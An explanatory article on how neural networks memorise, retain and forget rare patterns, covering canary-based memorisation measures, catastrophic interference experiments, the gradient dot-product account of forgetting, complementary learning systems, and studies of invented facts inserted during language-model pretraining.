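# Rare patterns, recency and forgetting in neural network training

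## What does it mean for a network to learn or forget a rare pattern?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training sets using examples. A program feeds the network text, images or other data, compares its output with the target output, and changes the values slightly to bring the two closer. It repeats this many thousands of times with different examples. Each change also alters the network's output on all other data, including examples from earlier in training, so both the frequency and the order of the data matter. Training reinforces a pattern throughout if it occurs in a million documents, but the network has only a few chances to learn one that occurs in three. Those chances are far apart, and the updates between them can gradually undo what the network learned.

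### How training changes a network

A network's weights are its adjustable values. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. For instance, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss on a passage is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that follow. The gradient measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A gradient step changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

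Using the whole data set for every step would cost too much, so each step uses a batch, a small sample of often 32 to 1,024 examples. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, a study of what language models retain from private text, give the basic update in this form:

θ_new = θ_old − η · (1/m) · Σ ∇L(x, y, θ_old)

Here θ stands for the weights, m for the number of examples in the batch, and ∇L for the gradient of the loss on one example x with right answer y. The sum covers only the current batch, so an example outside it doesn't affect the step, however much the step worsens the network's performance on that example.

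The factor η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Some training runs hold it constant, but most change it over time according to a schedule, such as a short warm-up followed by a smooth decline along a cosine curve. The schedule matters for any comparison between early and late data. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers for 90 epochs (an epoch is one full pass through the training data) and cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 60. An update just before the cut therefore moved the weights about ten times as far as a similar update just after it. Weight decay is a penalty, added to the loss, that grows with the size of the weights. In its usual form it pulls each weight slightly towards zero at every step, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps counteracting that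 pull.

Large models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining uses a large and broad body of data, such as text from the web. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, more specific data set, such as customer questions with good answers. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, the pretraining data no longer appear during fine-tuning. An encounter is a training update on data that contain a given pattern, and the encounter interval is the number of steps or tokens between one encounter and the next. A pattern that occurs only in the pretraining data has no encounters during fine-tuning.

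### What counts as rare

A rare pattern can be anything learnable that occurs seldom in the training data. Four kinds recur in the research:

- A string seen once. Carlini and colleagues added the single sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. Given the opening words and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number. Training that makes several passes over such data has one encounter with the sentence per pass.
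- A fact in a few documents, such as the birthplace of an obscure botanist that three web pages mention. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, describe a count of this sort for strings: the number k of training examples that contain the string. With a large k, a string that a model can reproduce may be common knowledge, such as a city's postal code; with a very small k it may be one person's phone number. For facts the count is harder to take, since each page can word the fact differently.
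- A small subgroup of images, such as hairless cats among thousands of ordinary cat photographs. No two of the pictures are alike, yet learning one can help with the next. In the work that Wei and colleagues survey, memorising rare and atypical examples improved performance on similar rare subgroups.
- A behaviour tied to an unusual context. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models at OpenAI to rewrite rough emails. In a few training examples the rewritten email ended with a four-digit code that belonged to one invented sender, and the input did not contain the code. The model had to learn to write 2,8,9,3 for Noel Adler and for nobody else. A test that never mentions Adler cannot detect whether it did.

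A pattern can appear many times and still be a small share of the training data. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, using canaries, which are artificial examples inserted into training data to measure memorisation. They inserted one canary 10,000 times among a billion word sequences. The trained model assigned it about 1,000 times the probability of a random alternative, still far too little for anyone to extract it. By contrast, the small news model completely memorised a nine-digit number from one inserted copy. The researchers attributed the low Smart Compose scores to the quantity of data, since that model was trained on each canary fewer times than a model that trains for many epochs. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the effect of a pattern's share of the data but does not measure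 it.

When training batches are drawn at random from one mixture, a pattern's share of the data determines its average encounter interval for a given batch size. With batches of 100 sequences, a pattern that occupies one sequence in 100,000 appears about once every 1,000 steps, whether the data contain ten copies of it or ten million. The number of copies and the share are easy to confuse in experiments because raising one often raises the other. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the total number of training examples fixed, so each extra copy of a canary replaced an ordinary example. In an image task with 128 copies of each canary, canaries made up 46% of the training data.

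Oddness of content is separate from both. Carlini and colleagues note that a language model trained on English should give "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. An ordinary sentence that occurs once needs little learning of its own, because general patterns of English already predict most of it. Those patterns don't help predict random digits, so random digits are useful as canaries, since anything a model has learned about a particular sequence came from seeing it in training. An odd string can also be common, because thousands of websites may carry the same garbled footer.

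### Shuffled and sequential training

Shuffled training draws all the data from one mixture in random order, while sequential training uses one data set after another, so the mixture changes over time. The most familiar example of sequential training is pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Once training moves to the second data set, no batch contains examples from the first, and performance on the first can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

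A network can forget an example even in shuffled training, where everything stays in the mixture, because between two encounters with that example it updates on others. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, proposed treating each batch as a miniature task. They trained image classifiers in random order and recorded a forgetting event whenever the network classified an image correctly at one presentation and wrongly at the next. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 92% of the training images had no forgetting events across five runs. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, only 31% had none. These counts miss cases where the network forgot an image but recovered before its next presentation.

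Carlini and colleagues observed the same effect with a single string. They placed this canary at a fixed point near the start of each epoch and measured how strongly the model favoured it after every batch. The score jumped each time the model trained on the canary, then fluctuated and generally fell until the next time.

In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) separated the damage that sequential training does through changes in the data from the damage due only to the absence of old data. They cut data sets into chunks with the same mix of classes and trained on one chunk after another, without going back. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, a network with access to all the data reached 73.7% accuracy. With ten identically mixed chunks it reached 63.4%, and with ten chunks that each held different classes, 53.0%. About half of the drop therefore arose without any change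 in the kind of data, even though the method stored a limited number of old examples for reuse. In a run of plain training on 50 chunks, the network lost the particulars of old images but kept something general from them. Accuracy on the images of a finished chunk fell quickly from 100% to the level of images the network had never trained on, while accuracy on those unseen images kept rising.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, tried to measure this loss without reference to any task. They trained a network on answers drawn from its own predictions, which contain no new information, and recorded how far its predictions then shifted on average. In small networks the shift stayed above zero throughout training, even when the data distribution never changed, and it rose sharply when the task changed. On their account, the network both learns something new and loses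 something old with every update of this kind. They also prove that exact Bayesian updating, which practical network training approximates at best, would cause no such loss.

### How researchers measure learning and forgetting

Task accuracy, the share of test items that a model gets right, is the simplest measure, but it is coarse. Sanati and colleagues observe that a model's outputs can change without changing its score. Forgetting a rare pattern may also barely affect the score. If ten items in a test of 10,000 depend on the pattern, losing it completely lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

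The log probability of the right answer shows smaller changes. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 scores log2(1/8), or −3 bits, and if the probability rises to 1/2, the score rises to −1 bit. The score of a longer string is the sum of its tokens' scores. But the score depends on the string's content as well as on training, so it needs to be compared either with the scores of similar strings that were not in the training data or with the score the same string gets from a model trained without it.

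A test of verbatim reproduction checks whether the model will write the string out. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in their survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, report that researchers mostly prompt the model with 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50. The result depends on the prompt and on what counts as a match. The survey calls a passage discoverable if the training text itself works as a prompt, and extractable if somebody without access to the training data can find a prompt that works. In one study the survey covers, accepting near-copies as well as exact ones could double the measured amount of memorisation.

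Membership inference tests use a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training data. The crude version classifies an example as training data whenever the model's loss on it is low. Better versions compare the model with others that did not train on the example, since some examples have a low loss in any competent model. Jagielski and colleagues use such tests to define forgetting. By their definition, a model has forgotten an example if, a stated number of steps after last training on it, the test succeeds no more often than a set rate, such as the 50% expected from random guessing.

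The exposure score, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, applies to canaries. The researcher draws the secret part of the canary at random from a list of candidates, trains the model, and then ranks all the candidates by the probability that the model gives them. The score is

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the true string)

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and the true string ranks 4th. Its exposure is 10 − 2 = 8 bits. Only 4 in 1,024 candidates, or one in 2⁸, rank that high. The top rank would give the maximum of 10 bits and the bottom rank 0. A canary that the model never trained on ranks around 512th on average, which gives 1 bit, so a score near 1, rather than 0, indicates no learning. The maximum depends on the length of the list, so scores from lists of different lengths are hard to compare.

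A top rank does not guarantee that the model will produce the string. In one of Carlini and colleagues' models, the canary "The random number is 281265017" ranked first among a billion candidates, yet the most likely digit after the opening words was 0, so a program that picked the most likely digit at each step would have got the first digit wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore report exposure and exact recovery separately.

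A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A model trains on emails that contain one customer's code, which comes from a list of 1,024, and then trains on unrelated text. For simplicity, we assume the model predicts the whole code in one step and outputs the most likely one.

| Measure | Before any encounter | After the encounters | After further training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
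| Log probability of the code | −10 bits (1/1,024) | −1 bit (1/2) | −5 bits (1/32) | 5/9, or 56% |
| Exposure | 1 bit (rank 512) | 10 bits (rank 1) | 8 bits (rank 4) | 7/9, or 78% |
| Verbatim reproduction | no | yes | no | none |

Retention here is the share of the learned gain that remains after further training. Someone who asks the model for the code gets a wrong answer and concludes that the code is gone, but using the model to rank the candidates would find it in four guesses. Jagielski and colleagues note that in real models, too, accuracy can fall while traces of single examples remain detectable. They add that, conversely, a model can do well on a whole class of inputs without retaining the specifics of any one training example.

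### Learning a pattern and keeping it

Whether a network learns a rare pattern and whether it retains recent patterns better than old ones are separate questions. The first is about how much the encounters add, and the second is about what happens afterwards. Jagielski and colleagues trained a speech recognition model on canaries that they repeated 20 times and then removed. Exposure was 14.0 on removal and 5.6 after another 10,000 steps, so the model had learned the canaries well and then lost much of what it had learned. The rarest canaries in Smart Compose, at about one in a billion sequences, showed negligible exposure at the end of training. A single measurement like this cannot distinguish a string that the model never learned from one that it learned and then lost.

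A definition of forgetting can also hide the difference between an example the model forgot and one it never learned. Jagielski and colleagues' definition counts an example that the model never memorised as immediately forgotten, so a rate of forgetting means little without the starting level. In one of their procedures, they train a model on ordinary data up to a chosen step, update it on a batch of special examples, and then return to the ordinary data. They run the privacy test throughout and compare the results with those from a second model that never received the special examples. The jump in the test result when the special examples are inserted measures learning, and the decline afterwards measures forgetting.

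## Why can learning something new damage something old?

A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so an update that improves one answer can make another worse. In 1989 and 1990, psychologists studying whether networks could model human memory found that this damage could be almost total. Neural network researchers had known about the damage in the 1980s, but they often described it as mild or easy to avoid.

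### The first experiments

In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen trained a network to add single digits ("connectionist" was the psychologists' word for neural networks of this kind). According to Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989), the network had 28 input units, 24 output units and 50 hidden units between them. Each unit holds a number. Each digit switched on three neighbouring input units, and digits that differ by one shared two of those units. The inputs for 3+1 and 3+2 therefore shared five of their six digit units.

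The network learned all the problems when they came in random order. McCloskey and Cohen then trained it on 17 sums that involve a one until every answer was right, and only afterwards on 17 sums that involve a two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. Hetherington and Seidenberg report a score of 57% on the ones after a single round.

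A second experiment copied a test of human memory that Barnes and Underwood had run in 1959. Their subjects learned to answer each nonsense syllable in a list with an adjective, such as "regal" for "dax", and then learned a new adjective for every syllable. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares the human results with the network's. People could still recall more than half of the first list when their learning of the second had levelled off. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got any answers right on the second. Each input to the network also included a marker showing which list it belonged to, so the network had the information it needed to tell the two apart.

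Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested whether networks could tell items they had studied from new ones. He used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input as their output, so a close copy indicates a familiar item. The networks studied the items one after another and rapidly forgot even well-learned items as new ones arrived. More training did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. Sharkey and Sharkey's later analysis, which French summarises, suggests that this happens because a network that has learned to copy enough items can copy almost anything, so every item seems familiar.

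McCloskey and Cohen concluded that the disruption was a serious problem for using such networks to model human learning, since people learn most things in sequence and almost never lose the earlier material completely. Ratcliff's two results also conflict with human recognition memory, because people forget well-learned items gradually and recognise items better the more they study them.

Hetherington and Seidenberg thought McCloskey and Cohen's conclusion too strong. They rebuilt the network and saw the same collapse, from 16 correct answers out of 16 to an average of 2.8 after five passes through the twos. They then put the ones back into training, mixed with sums involving a three that the network had never practised. The ones recovered from 12.5% to 86.3% correct in three passes. By itself, this recovery is weak evidence that the network had retained anything, since the new sums improved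 at a similar rate over the first five passes. But over 25 passes the network made fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, while a network trained on both sets from the start found them equally hard, so some trace of the ones had survived. Hetherington and Seidenberg argued that training in strict blocks is not much like the way children learn, and that a little practice on old sums would repair much of the damage. French adds that later work found cases of more severe loss. In any case, their argument offers little reassurance about rare patterns, because it relies on the old material coming back soon.

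### The gradient rule

The damage from a single update follows from the update formula. Let A be an old example and B a new one, with losses L_A and L_B and gradients g_A and g_B at the current weights. A gradient step on B changes the weights by −η·g_B, where η is the learning rate. Any small change δ in the weights changes L_A by about g_A · δ. Putting in the step on B for δ gives

change in L_A ≈ −η · (g_A · g_B)

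The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the two examples need similar weight changes, and a step on B also lowers the loss on A. This is how training on some examples improves a network's answers on others. If the product is zero, the step leaves A's loss unchanged, to a first approximation. This happens when the two examples depend on different weights, or when they share weights but agreement on some cancels disagreement on others. If the product is negative, the step on B raises the loss on A. The same rule holds for a batch if g_B is the batch's average gradient.

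The approximation leaves out an important case. If the network has learned A perfectly, L_A is at its minimum and g_A is zero, so the rule predicts no change at all. The change then comes from the next term in the expansion, which depends on the curvature of the loss:

½ · η² · (g_B · H_A g_B)

Here H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of L_A. At a minimum this term can't be negative, so the first small step away from a perfect fit never helps A and usually hurts it a little. After that step g_A is no longer zero, and a training step on A would partly reverse the movement. If training on B continues in the same direction, the dot product is negative and the damage grows faster.

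### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Its loss is half the squared error. Training example A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Training on A from weights of (0, 0) changes only w₁, because the second input is zero, and ends with weights of (1, 0).

Example B has the input (0.6, 0.8) and the target 0. With weights (1, 0), the model outputs 0.6, which is too high, so training on B lowers both weights in proportion to B's inputs. At a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the remaining error on B.

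| Steps on B | Weights | Answer on A (target 1) | Answer on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | (0.82, −0.24) | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.73, −0.36) | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| many | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |

The answer on A falls from 1 to 0.64. On the first step g_A is zero, so the rise in the loss on A from 0 to 0.0162 comes entirely from curvature. At the start of the second step the gradients are (−0.18, 0) for A and (0.18, 0.24) for B. Their dot product is −0.0324, so the rule gives a rise of 0.5 × 0.0324 = 0.0162. The actual rise is about 0.0203, and the difference again comes from curvature.

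The model had room for both examples. Weights of (1, −0.75) give 1 on A and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on B. Training on B alone doesn't find them, because gradient descent stops at the nearest weights that answer B correctly, and A has no influence on where that is. Training that keeps alternating between A and B does approach (1, −0.75). The order of training therefore caused the loss. (A network can also forget because it lacks the capacity to fit all its data, which is a separate cause.)

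Now suppose B has the input (0, 1) instead. If its target is 0, the model already answers correctly and no weight changes. If its target is 5, training raises the second weight to 5 and leaves the first at 1, so the answer on A is still exactly 1. The error on B was large, but correcting it didn't change the weight that A uses.

### How similarity and repetition change the loss

In a linear model one can work out exactly how the damage depends on the similarity of two tasks. Keep A as it was, and let B's input be (c, s), where c² + s² = 1. The number c is the overlap between the two inputs, 0.6 in the example, and s is the part of B that A doesn't share, 0.8. Suppose that some pair of weights answers both tasks, and that after training on A the second weight is still wrong by an amount r, which was 0.75. The error on B is then s·r, and correcting it shifts the answer on A by

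shift = c · s · r

In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.36. The shift is zero at c = 0, where the tasks share no weight, and at c = 1, where their inputs are the same. In the second case the model already gets B right, because a single pair of weights can fit both tasks. For a fixed r, the shift is largest when c and s are both about 0.71, so moderately similar tasks damage each other most.

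The result changes if similar inputs need different answers. If B's target stays at 0 while its input moves closer to A's, the weights that satisfy both tasks move further away, r grows as c/s, and the shift becomes c². The shift is 0.36 at an overlap of 0.6 and 0.90 at 0.95. If the two inputs coincide, it is 1 and B overwrites A completely. McCloskey and Cohen's tasks likewise switched on nearly the same input units but required different answers.

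Repeated training on both tasks reduces the damage whenever one set of weights can solve both. After B, further training on A restores its answer to 1 and leaves the weights at (1, −0.48). The answer on B is now off by 0.216, down from 0.6 the first time, so B needs less training. A second round of training on B lowers the answer on A by only 0.13, and a third lowers it by 0.047. Each full round multiplies the damage by c², where c is the overlap. With an overlap of 0.6, three further rounds bring the damage below a tenth of its first value. With an overlap of 0.95, the same reduction takes 23 rounds, because two nearly identical inputs give the model very little information about the direction in which they differ. If the tasks directly contradict each other, repetition doesn't help, and the weights swing back and forth.

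These linear results assume that the model trains to completion on each task and that the inputs stay fixed. In a deep network, the hidden units compute features of the input, and training changes those features, so the overlap between two examples can rise or fall. The linear results are a guide to what to look for in large models, but they don't predict how much a particular model will forget.

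### What the rule means for a rare pattern

Suppose A is a rare pattern, such as one customer's code, and B is everything else in the training data. Training on any example in B that shares weights with A can damage what the model learned about A, even if the two are unrelated in meaning. An update on B may happen to improve the model's answer on A, but only training on A again produces a correction that grows with the error in that answer. Carlini and colleagues' canary score fits this account, since it jumped each time the model encountered the canary and generally fell until the next encounter.

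Training on pictures of similar cats helps a network learn a picture of a hairless cat, because the gradients from these pictures can have a positive dot product with its gradient, but training on other examples doesn't help the network learn a random code in this way.

The rule also gives a rough condition for learning a rare pattern in shuffled training. Let p be the pattern's share of the training examples, and let ḡ be the average gradient of all the others. The average change in the pattern's loss per step is about

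−η · [ p · |g_A|² + (1 − p) · (g_A · ḡ) ]

The first term in the brackets comes from encounters with the pattern and always lowers its loss. The second comes from the rest of the data. If p is one in 100,000, the first term is a hundred-thousandth of |g_A|², so a very slight average conflict with the other data is enough to cancel it. For a common pattern, the same conflict would cancel only a small part of the first term.

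Updates that don't work against the old pattern on average can still gradually erase it. In a linear model with d weights, two random inputs of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 weights. Correcting an error of size 1 on a new random input therefore shifts the answer on A by about 0.01 in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, many of the shifts cancel, and the total after n corrections is typically about √(n/d). That is 0.1 after 100 corrections and 1 after 10,000. Larger models therefore forget more slowly in this idealised case. Real sentences overlap more than random inputs because they share words and grammar, and some of their effects are systematic. For example, training a language model on new text can lower the probability of tokens that don't appear in that text.

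### Overlap inside the network

In a network with hidden units, the overlap that matters is partly internal. French had argued since 1991 that catastrophic forgetting is largely a consequence of overlap between the patterns of hidden activity that different examples produce. The gradient rule supports him. For the weights that lead from the hidden units to the output, the dot product splits into two factors:

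g_A · g_B = (e_A · e_B) × (h_A · h_B)

Here h_A and h_B are the hidden units' activations on the two examples, and e_A and e_B are the error signals at the output. In the networks of that period, activations usually lay between 0 and 1, so the second factor was never negative. That factor determines how strongly the two examples interact, while the errors determine whether this helps or harms. Two examples that activate entirely different hidden units can't interfere with each other through these weights.

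French's remedy, activation sharpening, added a step to ordinary training. For each example, the program slightly raised the activity of the most active hidden units, lowered that of the rest, and adjusted the weights to match. The hidden patterns became sparser and overlapped less, and forgetting fell considerably as long as the network did not have too many patterns to learn. The effect of overlap is easier to test in a network called ALCOVE, where a researcher can set the overlap directly. Each hidden unit in ALCOVE responds only to inputs within a certain distance of its own position. Interference increases with that distance and nearly disappears when the distance is very small.

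Removing the overlap weakens generalisation, because a network generalises by using the same weights for similar examples. French reports that sparse codes led to poorer performance on new examples. McClelland and colleagues similarly object that nothing a network learns about robins can transfer to sparrows if the two activate no common units. Forgetting is hard to design out of a network because the positive dot products behind generalisation and the negative ones behind forgetting come from the same shared weights.

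French's second reason for the severity of the damage is that the loss can change abruptly with the weights. He describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small move ruins what the network has learned. His evidence is Kolen and Pollack's work on a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, in which very small changes to the starting weights greatly altered the time it took to learn. That experiment did not test whether old knowledge survives, so it supports the idea only indirectly. Cliffs may make forgetting more sudden, but they aren't necessary for it, since the two-weight model has none and still loses more than a third of its answer on A.

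The overlap account also explains why some networks hardly forget. In 1993 McRae and Hetherington trained networks on a random sample from a highly regular domain before giving them new items in sequence, and the catastrophic interference disappeared. New items from such a domain mostly follow rules the network has already learned, so the errors and the resulting updates are small. By the same reasoning, French notes that the most damaging new examples have inputs very similar to old ones but need quite different outputs. A pretrained language model has learned many of the regularities of language, and ordinary new text should disturb those less than it would disturb what an untrained network first learns. Exceptions to the rules, and strings that follow none, are less protected from forgetting.

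Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe current language models in similar terms. Their survey, *Beyond Static Models*, covers how such models learn from successive data sets, and calls an update a "collision" if it overwrites something old knowledge still depends on. They say new training can disturb attention patterns (which determine how the model combines information from different parts of a text) and internal features, among other things. Their framework sorts methods by how the methods handle collisions, but does not measure how often collisions happen or which weights they involve.

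### Two learning systems and the case for mixing

In response to the 1989 results, McClelland and colleagues asked how the brain learns a new fact quickly while keeping old knowledge intact, rather than looking for a network that doesn't forget. Their theory of complementary learning systems assigns the two jobs to different structures. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a new event after one or a few exposures, using sparse patterns of activity that overlap little. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and holds general knowledge. During rest, sleep and recall, the hippocampus reinstates the stored event, which slightly changes the connections in the neocortex each time.

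The evidence came first from people and animals with damage to the hippocampus. After surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampus, a patient known as HM could form almost no new memories of events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. In two experiments on rats, damage within a day of learning reduced performance to chance, while later damage did much less harm. These results fit a gradual transfer of memories to the neocortex. Recordings from sleeping rats also showed that groups of hippocampal cells repeated patterns of joint activity from earlier exploration. However, McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that they had little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex.

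They used a simulation to explain why the neocortex should learn slowly. They trained a network designed by Rumelhart on facts about plants and animals, making 500 passes through the data in mixed order. The network first separated plants from animals, and later trees from flowers and birds from fish. When they mixed in the new fact that a sparrow is a bird, the network also gave correct answers about what sparrows have and can do. Its internal pattern for sparrows was close to its patterns for robins and canaries.

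Then they taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly. In one condition, called focused learning, they trained the network on the penguin facts alone. It learned them quickly, but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. Its answers about other birds became much worse. In the other condition, they mixed the penguin facts into the full training set and kept the learning rate the same. The network needed more presentations of the penguin facts to learn them, but learning them hardly interfered with what it had learned before.

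The gradient rule explains the difference. In focused learning, every step adjusts the network to fit the penguin, and no step corrects the answers for robins when they begin to change. In mixed training, the next robin example produces an error, and the resulting update counteracts that change. Over many rounds, the network settles on a change that suits both birds, in this case a separate place for penguins in its internal patterns. The learning has to be gradual because each penguin update must be small enough for the other updates to correct its side effects.

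French describes an experiment that suggests something similar happens in animals. Rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, and then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Rats that had learned both intervals in the same period could later switch between them quickly. French calls complete overwriting one reasonable interpretation of the first result, though slow relearning can have other causes.

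Mixed training protects material in proportion to how often it appears in the mixture. Robins and canaries were in every pass through McClelland and colleagues' data, whereas a fact that occurs once in a billion words gets far less correction. According to the theory, the brain can get around this problem because the hippocampus can reinstate a single event many times, turning one encounter into a long series of small updates. Ordinary network training has no such second store. Replay provides an external one by mixing old data into new training, while elastic weight consolidation instead penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Without such help, whether a network retains a rare pattern depends on how much it learns at each encounter and how much of that lasts until the next.

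## What happens to a fact the model has seen only a few times?

Researchers can follow a single fact through training by inventing it, much as they use canaries to follow single strings. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted descriptions of things that don't exist into the training data of partly trained language models and measured the effect after every update (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*). The probability the models assigned to the new facts jumped at each encounter and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later.

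### Invented facts in the middle of pretraining

The experiment used OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish the finished weights, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the order of the training data. This let Chang and colleagues resume pretraining almost as if it had never stopped. They used models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, each saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

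Researchers used GPT-4 to write 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia, including one about the fortieth government of Mars under a statesman called Zorgon. They inserted 40 of the passages into the training data once, 40 ten times in identical words, and 40 ten times with a new paraphrase each time. Each inserted passage took up part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens. This phase lasted 1,000 steps, with repeats 100 steps apart, and the researchers then trained the model on ordinary data for another 1,500 steps.

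They tested each passage with 15 probes, 1,800 in all. A probe is a sentence with its last few words missing, and the score is the log probability that the model gives to those words. There were five probes of each of these kinds for every passage:

- A memorisation probe copies a sentence from the passage, such as one about political reform on Mars that ends with "Zorgon's leadership".
- A paraphrase probe states the same fact in other words and has the same ending.
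- A composition probe is meant to require information from several sentences. For instance, the passage describes embassies on Jupiter's moons and later the signing of a pact, and the probe asks for the name of the agreement that this diplomacy produced.

Some of the composition probes can be answered without combining facts. One asks which of Jupiter's moons received embassies, and a single sentence of the passage states the answer. Scores on the composition probes are therefore only a loose measure of the model's ability to combine facts.

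The full effect of an encounter takes several steps to appear. The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, uses momentum, which means that each gradient keeps contributing to later updates with a weight that shrinks by a tenth per step. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest log probability within 50 steps of each encounter, by which time the remaining contribution is about half a percent. From this peak they calculated two quantities:

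immediate gain = (log probability at the peak) − (log probability just before the encounter)

retention = (log probability now − log probability before the first encounter) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first encounter)

They call these "effectivity" and "retainability".

### What each encounter adds

After an encounter, the model improved on all three kinds of probe, most on exact sentences, less on paraphrases and least on composition. The first encounter produced the largest gain, and later gains were roughly equal to each other. Part of each gain faded before the next encounter, but over ten encounters the log probability rose overall.

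Identical repeats produced larger jumps than paraphrased ones, even on the paraphrase and composition probes, but by step 2,000 the two sets of passages had reached a similar level. Training on paraphrases also nearly closed the gap between exact and reworded sentences, as one would expect if less of the gain came from learning particular words.

The 7-billion-parameter model learned more from each encounter with a fact than the 1-billion-parameter model when both started at the same learning rate, but more pretraining didn't increase the gain. A checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned a new fact no faster than one trained on 170 billion. The learning rate falls during pretraining, which could have hidden an improvement, so Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same constant learning rate for every checkpoint and again found none. They think longer pretraining teaches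 a model more facts because the model encounters more facts, and encounters them more often, while the effect of a single encounter stays about the same.

These gains are changes in log probability. The researchers did not test whether the model could produce the facts in its own output, and even a large gain doesn't guarantee that it can.

### How the gain fades

Chang and colleagues plotted retention against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak. The points lay close to a straight line. The line explained more than 80% of the variation for exact sentences and paraphrases, and more than 65% for composition. Its slope gives the decay constant a:

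change in retention ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two times after the last peak. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the constant a ranged from 0.14 to 0.26. The logarithm is to base 10, as the thresholds below confirm, so if a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000.

The paper describes this as a power law, but the equation is linear in the logarithm of time. Under a power law, retention would be proportional to t raised to a negative power, and the points would form a straight line only if both axes were logarithmic. The two curves can look almost the same over a limited range, but the fitted line crosses zero at a definite time, while a power law approaches zero but never reaches it.

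The constants for the 7-billion checkpoint at 500 billion tokens show how forgetting varied with the wording and the batch size:

| Probe | Identical repeats, batch of 2,048 | Paraphrased repeats, batch of 2,048 | Identical repeats, batch of 128 | Paraphrased repeats, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Composition | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

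With the large batch, facts the model had learned from paraphrases faded more slowly. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicate documents from training data improves language models, but the pattern has too many exceptions to establish this. It disappears with the small batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage, the paraphrased facts faded slightly faster on the exact and reworded sentences. In the 7-billion-parameter model at 1.5 trillion tokens, composition faded faster after training on paraphrases, at 0.19 against 0.16.

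That last checkpoint also forgot identical repeats more slowly than the earlier ones, with a constant of 0.20 on exact sentences instead of 0.25 or 0.26. The cause seems to be its learning rate, which had fallen to less than half its value at 500 billion tokens. When all three checkpoints trained at the same constant learning rate, the late one forgot no more slowly than the others. The gradient rule would predict slower forgetting at a low learning rate, because the updates that damage the fact are smaller.

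Batches of 128 sequences usually led to faster forgetting than batches of 2,048, though some decay constants were equal at the earliest checkpoint. The smaller batches also produced a larger immediate gain, since each sequence makes up more of the batch. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because Chang and colleagues kept the learning rate the same, although developers often lower it for smaller batches, and restarted the optimiser without its accumulated state. They tried only these two sizes.

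### The learnability threshold

If the line reaches zero, there is a time after which nothing remains of the gain. Let τ be that time. Setting retention to zero at τ in the equation above gives the retention at any earlier time t:

retention(t) ≈ a · log₁₀(τ / t)

Chang and colleagues call the corresponding interval between encounters the learnability threshold. On their account, a fact's probability can build up only if the model sees the fact again within this interval, while some of the gain from the last encounter remains. At longer intervals, the gain is gone before the next encounter, so the probability doesn't build up however long training lasts.

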